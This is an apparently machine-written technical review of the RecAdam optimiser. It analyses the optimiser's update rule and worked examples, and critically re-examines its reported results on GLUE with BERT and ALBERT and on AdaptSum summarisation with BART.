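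When a penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by √v̂ along with the task gradient, so the weights with the largest gradients on the new task get the least protection. Suppose two weights are equally far from θ*, but their new-task gradients are typically 0.1 and 0.001. As long as the penalty's gradient is small beside these, it pulls the first weight back 100 times less strongly than the second.

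There is also a problem early in training, when λ(t) is close to 0 and the penalty supplies almost the entire gradient. Adam would cancel the penalty's scale, so each weight would move toward θ* by about α per step whatever the value of γ. At the learning rate of 0.00002 that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, closing a gap of 0.05 would take about 2,500 steps.

Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) had already solved this problem for the ordinary pull toward zero. Their optimiser, AdamW, computes Adam's step from the task's gradient alone and subtracts the pull separately, so that all weights shrink at the same rate. RecAdam does the same with a pull toward θ*. The printed update is

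θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ · [λ(t) · α · m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε) + (1 − λ(t)) · γ · (θₜ₋₁ − θ*)]

The term with α is Adam's usual step on the new task, scaled by λ(t). The term with γ is the gradient of the quadratic penalty, scaled by 1 − λ(t). The schedule multiplier ηₜ changes the size of the whole step, for example during a warm-up. Because m̂ and v̂ contain only the new task's gradients, the penalty term moves every weight the same fraction of the way back to its pretrained value at each step.

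RecAdam must also keep a copy of the pretrained weights, θ*, in memory alongside the current weights and Adam's two averages. A newly added output layer has no pretrained values to return to, so Chen and colleagues trained it with ordinary Adam.

The same rate for every weight does not quite amount to the uniform penalty in the derivation. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when the scaling factors are fixed, decoupled decay is equivalent to a penalty inside the loss that is adjusted for those factors. Applied to RecAdam, their result gives an effective penalty of

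(γ/2) · Σᵢ sᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where sᵢ stands for √v̂ᵢ, the typical size of that weight's gradient on the new task. So the optimiser does, in effect, hold some weights more firmly than others. EWC also uses squared gradients to decide how firmly to hold each weight, but it takes them from the old data. RecAdam's come from the new data, and nothing ensures that the two agree.

The factor sᵢ is also why γ can be so large. If a weight's typical gradient is 0.0001, then γ = 5,000 acts like a coefficient of 0.5 inside the loss. This γ is therefore not directly comparable with the values from 0.00001 to 0.1 that He and colleagues tried in their dialogue experiments.

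### The learning rate missing from the printed update

In the printed update, the learning rate α multiplies Adam's step but not the penalty. With γ = 5,000, Chen and colleagues cannot have run the update as printed. Early in training λ(t) is near 0, so at a schedule multiplier of 1 each step would multiply the distance from θ* by about 1 − 5,000 = −4,999, and the weights would overshoot further every time. *Lipschitzness Effect of a Loss Function on Generalization Performance* (2023) derives from AdamW's update that the schedule multiplier times the decay coefficient must lie between 0 and 1, and here the product is 5,000.

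Yet when Chen and colleagues plotted the distance from θ* for runs with random starting weights, it dropped sharply early on, probably because their code multiplies the penalty by the learning rate as well. Both conventions exist for ordinary weight decay. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AdamW's decay term is multiplied by the learning rate, while in *Adaptive Friction in Deep Learning* (2024) it is not. PyTorch's *RAdam*, which is unrelated to RecAdam, includes the learning rate. The *RAdam* in optimi offers both versions, and according to its documentation, the decay coefficient probably needs to be smaller when the learning rate does not scale it.

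The update gives plausible step sizes when the learning rate is included. Each early step closes about 10% of the gap to θ*, because 0.00002 × 5,000 = 0.1. After 44 steps at the full learning rate, about 1% of the gap (0.9⁴⁴) remains. A randomly initialised model can therefore recover the original weights almost exactly well before t0, even at the smallest t0 that Chen and colleagues tried. The calculations below include the learning rate in the update.

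### A worked example: where the minimum goes

Chen and colleagues do not calculate how the fading penalty moves the best solution, but a model with one weight makes it easy to do. Let the new task's loss be (a/2)(θ − θ_T)², with its minimum at θ_T and curvature a. Ignoring Adam's scaling for now, the mixed loss is

λ · (a/2)(θ − θ_T)² + (1 − λ) · (γ/2)(θ − θ*)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimiser

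θ = [λa · θ_T + (1 − λ)γ · θ*] / [λa + (1 − λ)γ]

This is a weighted average of the old and new solutions. Since (1 − λ)/λ = exp(−k(t − t0)), the fraction of the way from θ* to θ_T is

1/(1 + (γ/a) · exp(−k(t − t0)))

This is the annealing curve delayed by ln(γ/a)/k steps. A larger γ therefore only postpones the release, without changing its shape or where it ends. Doubling γ adds only about 0.7/k steps, or 14 steps when k = 0.05.

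The table uses the old and new minima from the first section, θ* = 2 and θ_T = 6, with k = 0.05.

| Steps after t0 | λ(t) | Minimiser if γ/a = 1 | Minimiser if γ/a = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 44 | 0.9 | 5.60 | 2.01 |
| 92 | 0.99 | 5.96 | 2.08 |
| 138 | 0.999 | 6.00 | 2.67 |
| 170 | 0.9998 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 230 | 0.99999 | 6.00 | 5.81 |

With the stronger penalty, the best solution has barely moved by the time the new task has 99% of the weight. It then moves most of the way to 6 within about 140 steps. Both columns eventually reach 6, where the old loss is as high as after plain training.

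### A worked example: how far Adam can stray

The minimiser only shows where training is heading. How far a weight actually gets depends on Adam's steps, which have a roughly constant size. This example is likewise not from Chen and colleagues. Suppose that the new task pushes a weight in the same direction at every step, so that m̂/√v̂ stays near 1. The push is then λ(t) · α per step. At distance d from θ*, the pull back is (1 − λ(t)) · α · γ · d. The two balance when

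d = λ(t)/((1 − λ(t)) · γ) = exp(k(t − t0))/γ

The learning rate cancels out, so it doesn't affect the balance point. With γ = 5,000, the balance point is 0.0002 at t0 and rises to 0.02 over the next 4.6/k steps.

This is an upper limit on how far the weight can move, and the weight soon falls behind it. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the weight needs at least 1,000 steps to move by 0.02. With k = 0.05, the limit reaches 0.02 in 92 steps, and by then the penalty no longer limits the weight's movement.

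Treating the steps as a continuous curve gives an estimate of how much the penalty adds. With k = 0.05, a weight that starts at θ* is about 0.0001 away from it at t0. After that, it settles to about 30 steps behind a weight that has the same λ(t) on its Adam steps but no penalty. The lag is about 10 steps for k = 0.1 and shorter still for steeper curves. Real gradients change direction, so the exact figures will differ, but a lag of 30 steps is tiny in a run of thousands.

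When training starts from the original weights, these settings make RecAdam very similar to plain fine-tuning with a delayed and gradual start. Most of the delay comes from λ(t) shrinking Adam's steps, which would happen even with γ = 0. The penalty matters much more when training starts from random weights, because it has to bring the model back to θ*.

### What can remain after the penalty has gone

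By the end of training, the objective is the new task's loss alone. If that loss had only one minimum and training lasted long enough, RecAdam and plain fine-tuning would end at the same weights, with the same amount of forgetting. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from the path the weights take during training.

A neural network has many solutions, and the path training takes can affect which one it reaches. But fading the penalty gradually doesn't automatically lead to a better solution. In the two-weight example, both weights move by equal amounts as the uniform penalty fades, and they finish at w = 4 and v = 2, where plain training also ends, rather than at the harmless solution.

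The path can affect the final weights when training stops early. If λ(t) rises so slowly that training ends before the penalty has faded, the weights stay closer to θ*. When Chen and colleagues varied k on one task, smaller values left the weights closer to θ* at the end, but the model took longer to learn the task and risked not learning it fully. A constant penalty has the same trade-off.

RecAdam may also help by letting a new output layer train before the rest of the network changes much. When a developer adds this layer to BERT, its weights are random, so the gradients it passes to the other layers are poorly directed at first. The output layer learns freely from the beginning, while the penalty and the small λ(t) hold the other weights near θ*. By the time those weights can move, the gradients they receive are useful. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right,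 the benefit should be smaller for BART and T5, which already have a trained output layer when a second pre-training stage begins.

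## What RecAdam did for BERT and ALBERT

Chen and colleagues tested RecAdam only during fine-tuning, so their 2020 results don't cover a second pre-training stage. They used two encoder-only models, BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge. ALBERT-xxlarge is a successor to BERT with 235 million weights. It uses the same weights in every layer and was among the strongest models of its time.

*Recall and Learn* tested the models on eight of the nine English tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), leaving out one with a flawed dataset. It reports the median of five training runs for each model and task, which differed only in random seed. In every run, γ was 5,000. The search for each task covered four values of t0 (100, 250, 500 and 1,000) and five of k (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), and the best pair was kept.

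| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | BERT-base, plain | BERT-base, RecAdam | ALBERT, plain | ALBERT, RecAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 392,000 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 363,000 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
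| SST | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| STS | How close two sentences are in meaning | 5,700 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,500 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
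| Average, four large tasks | | | 90.2 | 90.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Average, four small tasks | | | 77.0 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| Average, all eight | | | 83.6 | 84.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

The scores for CoLA and STS are correlations with the human labels, multiplied by 100. The others are percentages of correct answers.

These figures come from the version published at the EMNLP conference. In their April 2020 preprint, Chen and colleagues reported lower averages for BERT-base (83.2 and 84.3), mainly because both QNLI scores were about three points lower.

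Nearly all of the gain is on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. RTE and CoLA account for 5.1 of the 8.0 points that BERT-base gained across the eight tasks, and 5.3 of ALBERT's 5.9. These tasks also have small development sets, the labelled examples that developers hold back to compare models. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) lists 277 sentence pairs in RTE's development set, so BERT-base's gain of 3.3 points on RTE is about nine more correct answers.

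### Twenty settings against one

Plain fine-tuning used one fixed set of hyperparameters per task, while RecAdam had up to 20 combinations of k and t0. Chen and colleagues picked the best combination using the same development sets on which they reported scores. Some combinations will score well on those sets by luck, so picking the best one inflates RecAdam's measured improvement.

The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the spread between runs. On the four small tasks, the best of five plain BERT-base runs averaged 77.9, which is 0.9 above the median. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.8. If all 20 settings were equally good and each had five runs of its own, the highest of the 20 medians would be about 0.8 points too high on average, nearly half of the reported gain of 1.7. The real figure depends on how many runs Chen and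 colleagues used to choose the settings, which they do not state.

Chen and colleagues also submitted BERT-base models fine-tuned with RecAdam to GLUE's test server, which keeps the correct answers hidden. The models averaged 80.1, against 79.1 for Devlin and colleagues' original BERT-base. This avoids scoring models on the data used to choose them, but the baseline is an older model with a different training recipe. Devlin and colleagues recommended three passes through the training data. Chen and colleagues' step counts are consistent with batches of 32 examples, which would mean about 100 passes for RTE. They also used Adam's bias correction, which the original recipe left out. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* that longer training with bias correction makes fine-tuning results much more consistent, even without a penalty like RecAdam's.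 We therefore can't tell from the test scores how much of the improvement came from RecAdam and how much from the better recipe. The comparison on the development sets is fairer in this respect, because Chen and colleagues reran plain fine-tuning.

### Later comparisons

Xu and colleagues reran RecAdam on BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, and compared it with a penalty of constant strength. They reported development-set scores on the four small tasks, averaged over ten seeds. Their MRPC scores are F1, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

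| BERT-large | CoLA | RTE | MRPC | STS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.13 | 70.18 | 90.77 | 89.61 | 78.42 |
| Constant penalty | 63.63 | 71.99 | 90.93 | 89.82 | 79.09 |
| RecAdam | 64.33 | 71.63 | 90.85 | 89.86 | 79.17 |
| R3F | 64.13 | 72.28 | 91.18 | 89.61 | 79.30 |

RecAdam gained 0.75 points over plain fine-tuning, less than half of its gain on BERT-base. It beat the constant penalty by only 0.08 points, even though Xu and colleagues tried 20 settings for RecAdam and six for the penalty. *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022) reports a similar comparison, also on BERT-large with ten seeds, in which RecAdam gained 0.55 points and the constant penalty 0.45. Together with the original results, these comparisons are reasonable evidence that pulling weights toward θ* helps a little on small classification tasks,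 but there is hardly any evidence that fading the pull adds to the benefit.

These reruns also weaken one of the more striking claims for RecAdam. Chen and colleagues reported that BERT-base with RecAdam beat the published average for BERT-large, 84.6 to 84.1. But their BERT-base already averaged 83.6 without RecAdam, and plain fine-tuning could take BERT-large above its published scores. On CoLA, the published BERT-large score was 60.6, but Xu and colleagues reached 63.1 with plain fine-tuning, above the 62.4 of BERT-base with RecAdam.

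R3F, the last method in the table, adds noise to the model's input and penalises the resulting change in its output. It has no term involving the original parameters, θ*, yet it gained slightly more than RecAdam. So a gain of this size doesn't require pulling the parameters toward θ*, and it isn't good evidence that RecAdam works by preserving old knowledge.

Chen and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuning does worse on small tasks because scarce data makes it unstable and prone to overfitting and forgetting. Overfitting seems the most likely of these to explain RecAdam's gains. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow saw no instability in BERT-base, but some BERT-large runs did no better than always guessing the most common label. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples but kept the original number of training steps, these failures almost disappeared. Scores on the development sets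 were still lower than with the full data, as expected from overfitting.

### Starting from random weights

The RecAdam scores in the first table come from models that started with random weights instead of the pre-trained BERT or ALBERT weights. On the four small tasks, BERT-base averaged 78.7 with RecAdam from random weights, 78.3 with RecAdam from pre-trained weights, and 77.0 with plain fine-tuning. With random starting weights, it scored 0.8 points higher on RTE than with pre-trained ones, 0.4 higher on both CoLA and MRPC, and the same on STS.

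Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because a model that starts at θ* stays nearby and may get stuck in a poor local minimum, while a random start gives it more room to search for a better solution.

A simpler explanation for why random starting weights work at all is that, by the previous section's estimate, the penalty pulls them almost all the way back to θ* before the model starts learning the task. The model could hardly have learned general English from RTE's 2,500 examples, so that knowledge has to come from θ*, whatever the starting weights were.

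If so, the two versions of RecAdam differ very little by the time they begin to learn the task, and the 0.4-point gap may well be chance. On RTE, 0.8 points is about two answers, while the best of the five runs from random weights beat their median by 2.9 points. There could still be a small real effect, though nobody appears to have tested for it. Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so it would still include gradients from the random network when the task begins to dominate, and these could change the size of the early steps.

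### Distance from the old weights on CoLA

To analyse forgetting, Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base on CoLA with nine values of k between 0.0001 and 1, and with the two extremes, a constant penalty and plain fine-tuning. They plotted the training loss on CoLA and the weights' Euclidean distance from θ*. In plain fine-tuning, the distance grew from zero. With RecAdam and a moderate k, it dropped early and then rose at a slowing rate. Smaller values of k left the weights closer to θ* at the end but slowed learning.

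Chen and colleagues call the smaller final distance "less forgetting". However, the GLUE runs did not use the settings that hold the weights near θ* longest. With k = 0.0001, λ(t) is still below 0.8 when training ends at step 13,400, so the penalty remains active throughout. In the GLUE runs, the penalty has almost vanished by step 1,100. The plots also leave out development scores, so they don't show whether models that stayed closer to θ* did better on CoLA.

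Distance is a doubtful measure of forgetting. In a digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. Changes in the network's internal activations predicted it no better, explaining 52% to 55% of the variation.

Fine-tuning on CoLA can move a model's weights without an obvious loss. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers to detect swapped neighbouring words from BERT-base's internal representations. In the upper half of the network, the classifiers' accuracy rose by 4.7 points after plain fine-tuning on CoLA and fell by 4.6 points after fine-tuning on SST. The direction of the change depended on the new task, because judging grammar relies on word order much more than judging film reviews does. Part of the improvement on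 CoLA came from where the model stored the information. The gain shrank to 1.5 points when the classifiers used the average of all tokens instead of the special first token that BERT uses for classification.

### The missing test of the old task

BERT's first-stage task was to fill in masked words, and Chen and colleagues never tested whether RecAdam helped the model keep that ability. The test is fairly easy to run. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to fine-tuned networks and measured perplexity on masked words in Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose after plain fine-tuning on CoLA and rose more after fine-tuning on SST, although the SST runs had more than twice as many steps. Restoring the last few layers to their original values reversed most of the increase.

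In their study of fine-tuning stability, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow found the same pattern in BERT-large after fine-tuning on RTE. Restoring the top 10 or so of its 24 layers to their pre-trained weights was often enough to recover the old ability. RecAdam pulls every layer back at the same rate, even though most of the forgetting occurs in the upper layers.

Masked-word perplexity is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise when the upper layers no longer suit the old output layer, even if the knowledge remains in lower layers. Another option is to retest the model on a task it learned earlier. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base on several GLUE tasks in turn and measured how much accuracy it lost on the earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 19.9 points on average, while LoRA, which freezes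 the original weights and trains small added matrices, lost 0.6. However, LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' results include no comparable measurement of what RecAdam kept.

This gap may not matter much for a finished classifier. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow see no clear reason why a model should stay good at filling in masked words after its final fine-tuning. They note that this ability might matter when supervised training is an intermediate step, for example to adapt a model to a new field, but they left that case to future work.

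## RecAdam in BART's second pre-training stage: the AdaptSum experiments

Yu and colleagues published AdaptSum in 2021 as a benchmark for summarisation in fields where labelled examples are scarce. They also used it to test RecAdam in the second pre-training stage of a generative language model.

Every experiment starts from BART-base, which has 139 million weights. The model is pre-trained a second time with either Adam or RecAdam, then fine-tuned on a few document-summary pairs from the target field. It is scored on its summaries of unseen documents. RecAdam is used only in the second pre-training stage, so no penalty keeps the weights near their earlier values during fine-tuning.

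| Field | What the model writes | Average length in words | Labelled examples | DAPT text | TAPT text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A summary of a chat | 20 | 300 | 212 MB | 7.9 MB |
| Email | A subject line | 4 | 300 | 705 MB | 14 MB |
| Film reviews | A summary of reviews | 21 | 300 | 62 MB | 3.3 MB |
| Debate | The topic under debate | 11 | 300 | 693 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Social media | The title of a Reddit post | 6 | 300 | 786 MB | 74 MB |
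| Science | A summary of a research paper | 150 | 100 | 291 MB | 0.4 MB |

For SDPT, AdaptSum uses XSum, a set of 204,000 news articles with summaries that average 21 words. It uses news because labelled examples are plentiful. News shares little vocabulary with the six target fields, which makes the transfer harder.

### Why the BERT results might not carry over

Yu and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that RecAdam's results from fine-tuning BERT on GLUE would apply to BART's second pre-training stage. A second pre-training stage is a different kind of training from fine-tuning, BART has a different structure from BERT, and the corpora for SDPT and DAPT are generally much larger than the GLUE datasets.

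A good score means something different in AdaptSum than in the BERT experiments, which used RecAdam to train the model on the same task that supplied the score. AdaptSum trains the model again after the RecAdam stage and before scoring it, so whatever RecAdam preserves has to last through that training and still be useful for summarising.

RecAdam applies a single penalty to BART's encoder, its decoder and the attention layers through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. In SDPT, the encoder still reads whole documents, as it did in pre-training, but the decoder must write a 21-word summary instead of reconstructing them. A developer might therefore want to hold the encoder closer to its pre-trained weights than the decoder, but RecAdam pulls both back at the same rate. In Variš and Bojar's Basque translation experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the penalty applied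 to the encoder or the decoder.

Other work also suggests that further training can affect the two kinds of model differently. *TSDAE* (2021) describes a method for learning sentence representations by rebuilding corrupted sentences. Training on text from specialised fields worked well when it started from BERT. Starting from BART or T5 gave a lower training loss than BERT did (1.7 and 1.3, against 2.7), but worse test results than a network with no pre-training. The suspected cause is that BART and T5 had already been trained so much on rebuilding text that they overfitted to it. DAPT and TAPT train BART further on the same kind of task.

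The argument from corpus size is the weakest of the three. It does not apply to TAPT, whose science corpus is only 0.4 MB. For SDPT, it depends on whether size means the number of examples or the amount of text. Two of the GLUE tasks have more examples than XSum, but their examples are sentence pairs, while XSum's are articles.

### Results in the six fields

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Field | Fine-tuning alone | SDPT | SDPT + RecAdam | DAPT | DAPT + RecAdam | TAPT | TAPT + RecAdam |
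|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 39.95 | 42.84 | 45.23 | 41.22 | 40.05 | 40.15 | 41.34 |
| Email | 24.71 | 25.16 | 26.97 | 26.50 | 25.66 | 25.30 | 25.73 |
| Film reviews | 25.13 | 25.45 | 26.06 | 24.25 | 25.78 | 25.27 | 25.65 |
| Debate | 24.48 | 25.61 | 25.17 | 26.71 | 25.01 | 24.59 | 24.70 |
| Social media | 21.76 | 22.43 | 23.25 | 22.95 | 21.51 | 22.81 | 23.01 |
| Science | 72.76 | 73.09 | 72.60 | 71.88 | 72.23 | 73.08 | 72.80 |
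| Average | 34.80 | 35.76 | 36.55 | 35.59 | 35.04 | 35.20 | 35.54 |

On average, RecAdam raised SDPT's score by 0.79 points and TAPT's by 0.34, but lowered DAPT's by 0.55. SDPT with RecAdam scored highest, 1.75 points above fine-tuning alone.

In some fields, RecAdam's effect was the opposite of its average effect. With SDPT, it lowered the scores for debate and science, leaving science slightly below fine-tuning alone. With TAPT, it lowered the score for science. With DAPT, it raised film reviews by 1.53 points and science by 0.35, while the other four fields fell by between 0.84 and 1.70. RecAdam improved 11 of the 18 scores.

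Dialogue accounts for half of RecAdam's total gain with SDPT and nearly 60% of its gain with TAPT. Over the other five fields, RecAdam's average gain is 0.46 with SDPT and 0.17 with TAPT.

### How much could be chance

Yu and colleagues report a single score for each combination and mention neither repeated runs nor random seeds. They ran ROUGE with settings that produce 95% confidence intervals, but left the intervals out of their tables. Those intervals would reflect only the choice of test documents, not the variation between training runs or between different choices of the 300 training examples.

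As a rough check, if RecAdam made no difference and each field had an even chance of improving, five or more of the six would improve about one time in nine (the TAPT result). Four or more would improve about one time in three (the SDPT result). The SDPT scores may not be six separate tests, because the same second stage on XSum can serve every field, so one lucky run could raise several scores at once.

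The selection of settings also favours RecAdam, as it did with BERT on GLUE. The team tried six values of t0 and five of k, 30 combinations in all, and kept the best, which gave RecAdam more chances to do well. They do not say which data they used to choose the combination, or whether they chose separately for each field.

An appendix reports two further scores: ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order. Averaging them over the six fields gives:

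| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 34.80 | 19.90 | 31.20 |
| SDPT | 35.76 | 20.32 | 31.78 |
| SDPT + RecAdam | 36.55 | 20.72 | 32.48 |
| DAPT | 35.59 | 20.44 | 31.75 |
| DAPT + RecAdam | 35.04 | 20.06 | 31.28 |
| TAPT | 35.20 | 20.07 | 31.47 |
| TAPT + RecAdam | 35.54 | 20.15 | 31.78 |

Each average changes in the same direction on all three measures, but on ROUGE-2 the gain with TAPT shrinks to 0.08 and three of the six fields get worse. The SDPT gain holds up better, at 0.41, although only three fields improve on that measure too.

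The choice of data mattered about as much as RecAdam. When the team replaced XSum with CNN/Daily Mail, a larger set of 287,000 news articles, the SDPT average fell from 35.76 to 35.07. They suggest that the model learns less about summarising from CNN/Daily Mail's longer summaries, which tend to copy wording from the article. Combining SDPT and DAPT, with two BART models that shared an encoder, gave 34.49, below fine-tuning alone. The team suspect that the two objectives interfered with each other.

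### The email experiment

The best evidence for forgetting comes from varying the length of TAPT on emails. Without RecAdam, the final summary score kept dropping as TAPT continued, and after three epochs it was below the 24.71 scored with fine-tuning alone. With RecAdam, it stayed at around 25.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that too much training on the emails made BART overfit to them and lose some of its general language ability, and that RecAdam preserved this ability.

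A steady decline over several epochs is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between two scores. It shows that long training on a small corpus can do harm and that RecAdam limits it, but it doesn't separate the two parts of the team's explanation. A model that has become too specialised in reconstructing emails could write worse subject lines even if it understood general English as well as before. A penalty on weight changes would help whether the cause was this specialisation or the forgetting of general English.

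Stopping early would also have avoided most of the harm. Plain TAPT scores 25.30 for email in the main results, so that run must have been short enough to avoid the decline. RecAdam scores 25.73, only 0.43 higher. On this evidence, RecAdam mainly helps TAPT by letting developers choose the number of epochs less carefully. That is useful when there are too few labelled examples to test several stopping points, although AdaptSum's email task had 1,960 validation examples.

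TAPT beat fine-tuning alone with 300 labelled examples or fewer, but did worse with a quarter or more of the full training set. The team suspects that the extra data made the forgetting from TAPT worse. A model with thousands of labelled examples may also be able to learn from them whatever TAPT would have taught it, so that only the damage from TAPT remains. Running RecAdam at these sizes would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the team compared only second stages without RecAdam.

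### Why DAPT lowered some scores

Gururangan and colleagues had found that DAPT on text from the task's own field never lowered a classifier's score. In AdaptSum, DAPT lowered the scores in two of the six fields, film reviews and science, by 0.88 points each.

Yu and colleagues looked for the reason in the vocabulary. For each field, they listed the 5,000 most frequent words in the DAPT corpus, the TAPT corpus and the task's validation set, leaving out very common words such as "the". They sampled the DAPT corpus down to about the size of the TAPT corpus to keep the comparison fair. Then they calculated how much of the validation vocabulary each corpus shared. They treated the TAPT corpus's overlap as an upper bound because that corpus comes from the task itself.

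The table sorts the fields by the gap between the two overlaps. The last two columns give the change in ROUGE-1 relative to fine-tuning alone.

| Field | DAPT corpus, million tokens | Overlap, DAPT corpus | Overlap, TAPT corpus | Change with DAPT | Change with DAPT + RecAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 153 | 48.1% | 51.9% | +1.19 | −0.25 |
| Email | 118 | 51.9% | 57.8% | +1.79 | +0.95 |
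| Dialogue | 45 | 37.6% | 44.6% | +1.27 | +0.10 |
| Debate | 123 | 53.5% | 62.5% | +2.23 | +0.53 |
| Film reviews | 11 | 46.6% | 61.2% | −0.88 | +0.65 |
| Science | 42 | 36.9% | 57.8% | −0.88 | −0.53 |

The two fields that DAPT harmed have by far the largest gaps, 14.6 and 20.9 percentage points. This fits the team's view that those corpora matched the task poorly, even though their sources sound suitable. The science corpus, for instance, came from an archive of computational-linguistics papers, and the task was to summarise papers in that field.

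Still, six fields is a small sample, and the pattern is not entirely regular. The overlap does not predict the effect of DAPT, because dialogue has almost as little overlap as science and gained 1.27 points. The gap also does not predict the size of the benefit among the other four fields, where debate has both the largest gap and the largest gain. Film reviews differ in other ways too. They have the smallest DAPT corpus, and their documents average 2,113 words, while the team cut every input to 1,024 tokens.

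### Does corpus size explain RecAdam's failure with DAPT?

Yu and colleagues suggest that RecAdam is less effective when the corpus is large. They point out that the DAPT corpora are comparatively small for film reviews and science, the domains where RecAdam helped. They also note that XSum has 204,000 samples, while many DAPT corpora have more than a million sentences.

The dialogue corpus is a problem for this explanation. It has 45 million tokens, barely more than the science corpus's 42 million, yet RecAdam lowered the dialogue score by 1.17 points. The comparison with XSum also compares a number of articles with a number of sentences. XSum's articles average about 354 words, so they contain some 72 million words in total, more than the dialogue or science corpus. RecAdam nevertheless had its largest gain, 2.39 points, with SDPT on dialogue.

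AdaptSum proposes that long training moves the weights far from θ*, which makes the penalty large and the loss unstable. The penalty's pull towards θ* does grow with distance, but the fraction of the distance it removes at each step doesn't, so a large distance alone doesn't make training unstable. A learning rate too high for the chosen γ would, but the instability would appear within a few steps, on a small corpus as well as a large one.

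Another of the team's explanations fits the scores better. They suggest that forgetting does little harm in DAPT because a large corpus teaches the model enough about the new field's language to make up for it. On this account, RecAdam leaves the model in between, with more of its old knowledge but less of the new. The last two columns of the table support this. RecAdam moved the score closer to that of fine-tuning alone in all six fields, and the average absolute difference fell from 1.37 points to 0.50. It removed most of the benefit where DAPT had helped and some or all of the damage where DAPT had hurt.

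One would expect this from a penalty that simply reduces how much the second stage changes the model. Such a penalty protects the model against a badly chosen corpus, but it also limits what the model gains from a good one. RecAdam does not distinguish between the two cases, since its pull depends only on the distance from θ*.

The SDPT results fit this account less well. Plain SDPT already improved results in every field, and RecAdam increased the improvement in four of them. Perhaps training on XSum first teaches the model to summarise and then ties it too closely to news, so keeping the model nearer to θ* lets it learn to summarise with less of that harm. AdaptSum varied the length of TAPT but not of SDPT, so we don't know whether stopping SDPT earlier would have worked as well.

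### From a brief hold to a permanent one

How long RecAdam protects the old weights depends on k and t0. Yu and colleagues tried k values of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. Even with the largest of these, the protection fades at one-fifth the speed of the slowest setting for BERT. They tried t0 values from 500 to 1,000 in steps of 100.

Each update used 40 examples (ten batches of four), so one pass through XSum takes about 5,100 steps. The table shows λ(t), the weight on the new task's loss, for t0 = 1,000.

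| k | λ at the start | After 5,100 steps | After 51,000 steps | Step at which λ reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,460 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 5,600 |
| 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 47,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 460,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.6 million |

In the top row, the penalty is almost gone before the model has seen a third of XSum. In the bottom row, λ rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 over ten passes, so the penalty is practically constant. For the three smallest values of k, moving t0 from 500 to 1,000 changes λ by at most about 0.01, so 18 of the 30 combinations amount to little more than three different settings.

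Yu and colleagues don't report γ or the k and t0 they selected. The AdaptSum scores therefore can't show whether gradual release helped, because the winning runs may not have released the penalty at all. If γ was 5,000, as for BERT, the rows differ greatly. As calculated earlier, Adam can move a weight at most exp(k(t − t0))/γ from θ*. With k = 0.000001, this limit is only about 0.0002 after 51,000 steps, so the second stage could hardly change the model. With k = 0.01, the limit passes 0.02 within 500 steps of t0 and soon stops constraining the weights.

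The value of k that releases the weights first in a long run can also hold them most tightly in a short one. The TAPT corpus for science is about the size of the task's 100 training papers, which would give two or three updates per epoch, so even 50 epochs would take only 125 steps. With k = 0.01 and t0 = 500, λ would reach just 0.02 by the end, and Adam's steps would never exceed 2% of their normal size. This may be why the science score with TAPT and RecAdam, 72.80, is almost identical to that of fine-tuning alone, 72.76, although scores can be close for other reasons.

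An epoch over the 14,436 training emails takes about 360 steps. With k = 0.01, the penalty would be gone after three or four epochs, and the score should then start to fall as it did with ordinary Adam. If the score stayed level much longer, k was probably smaller, which would again mean a nearly constant penalty.

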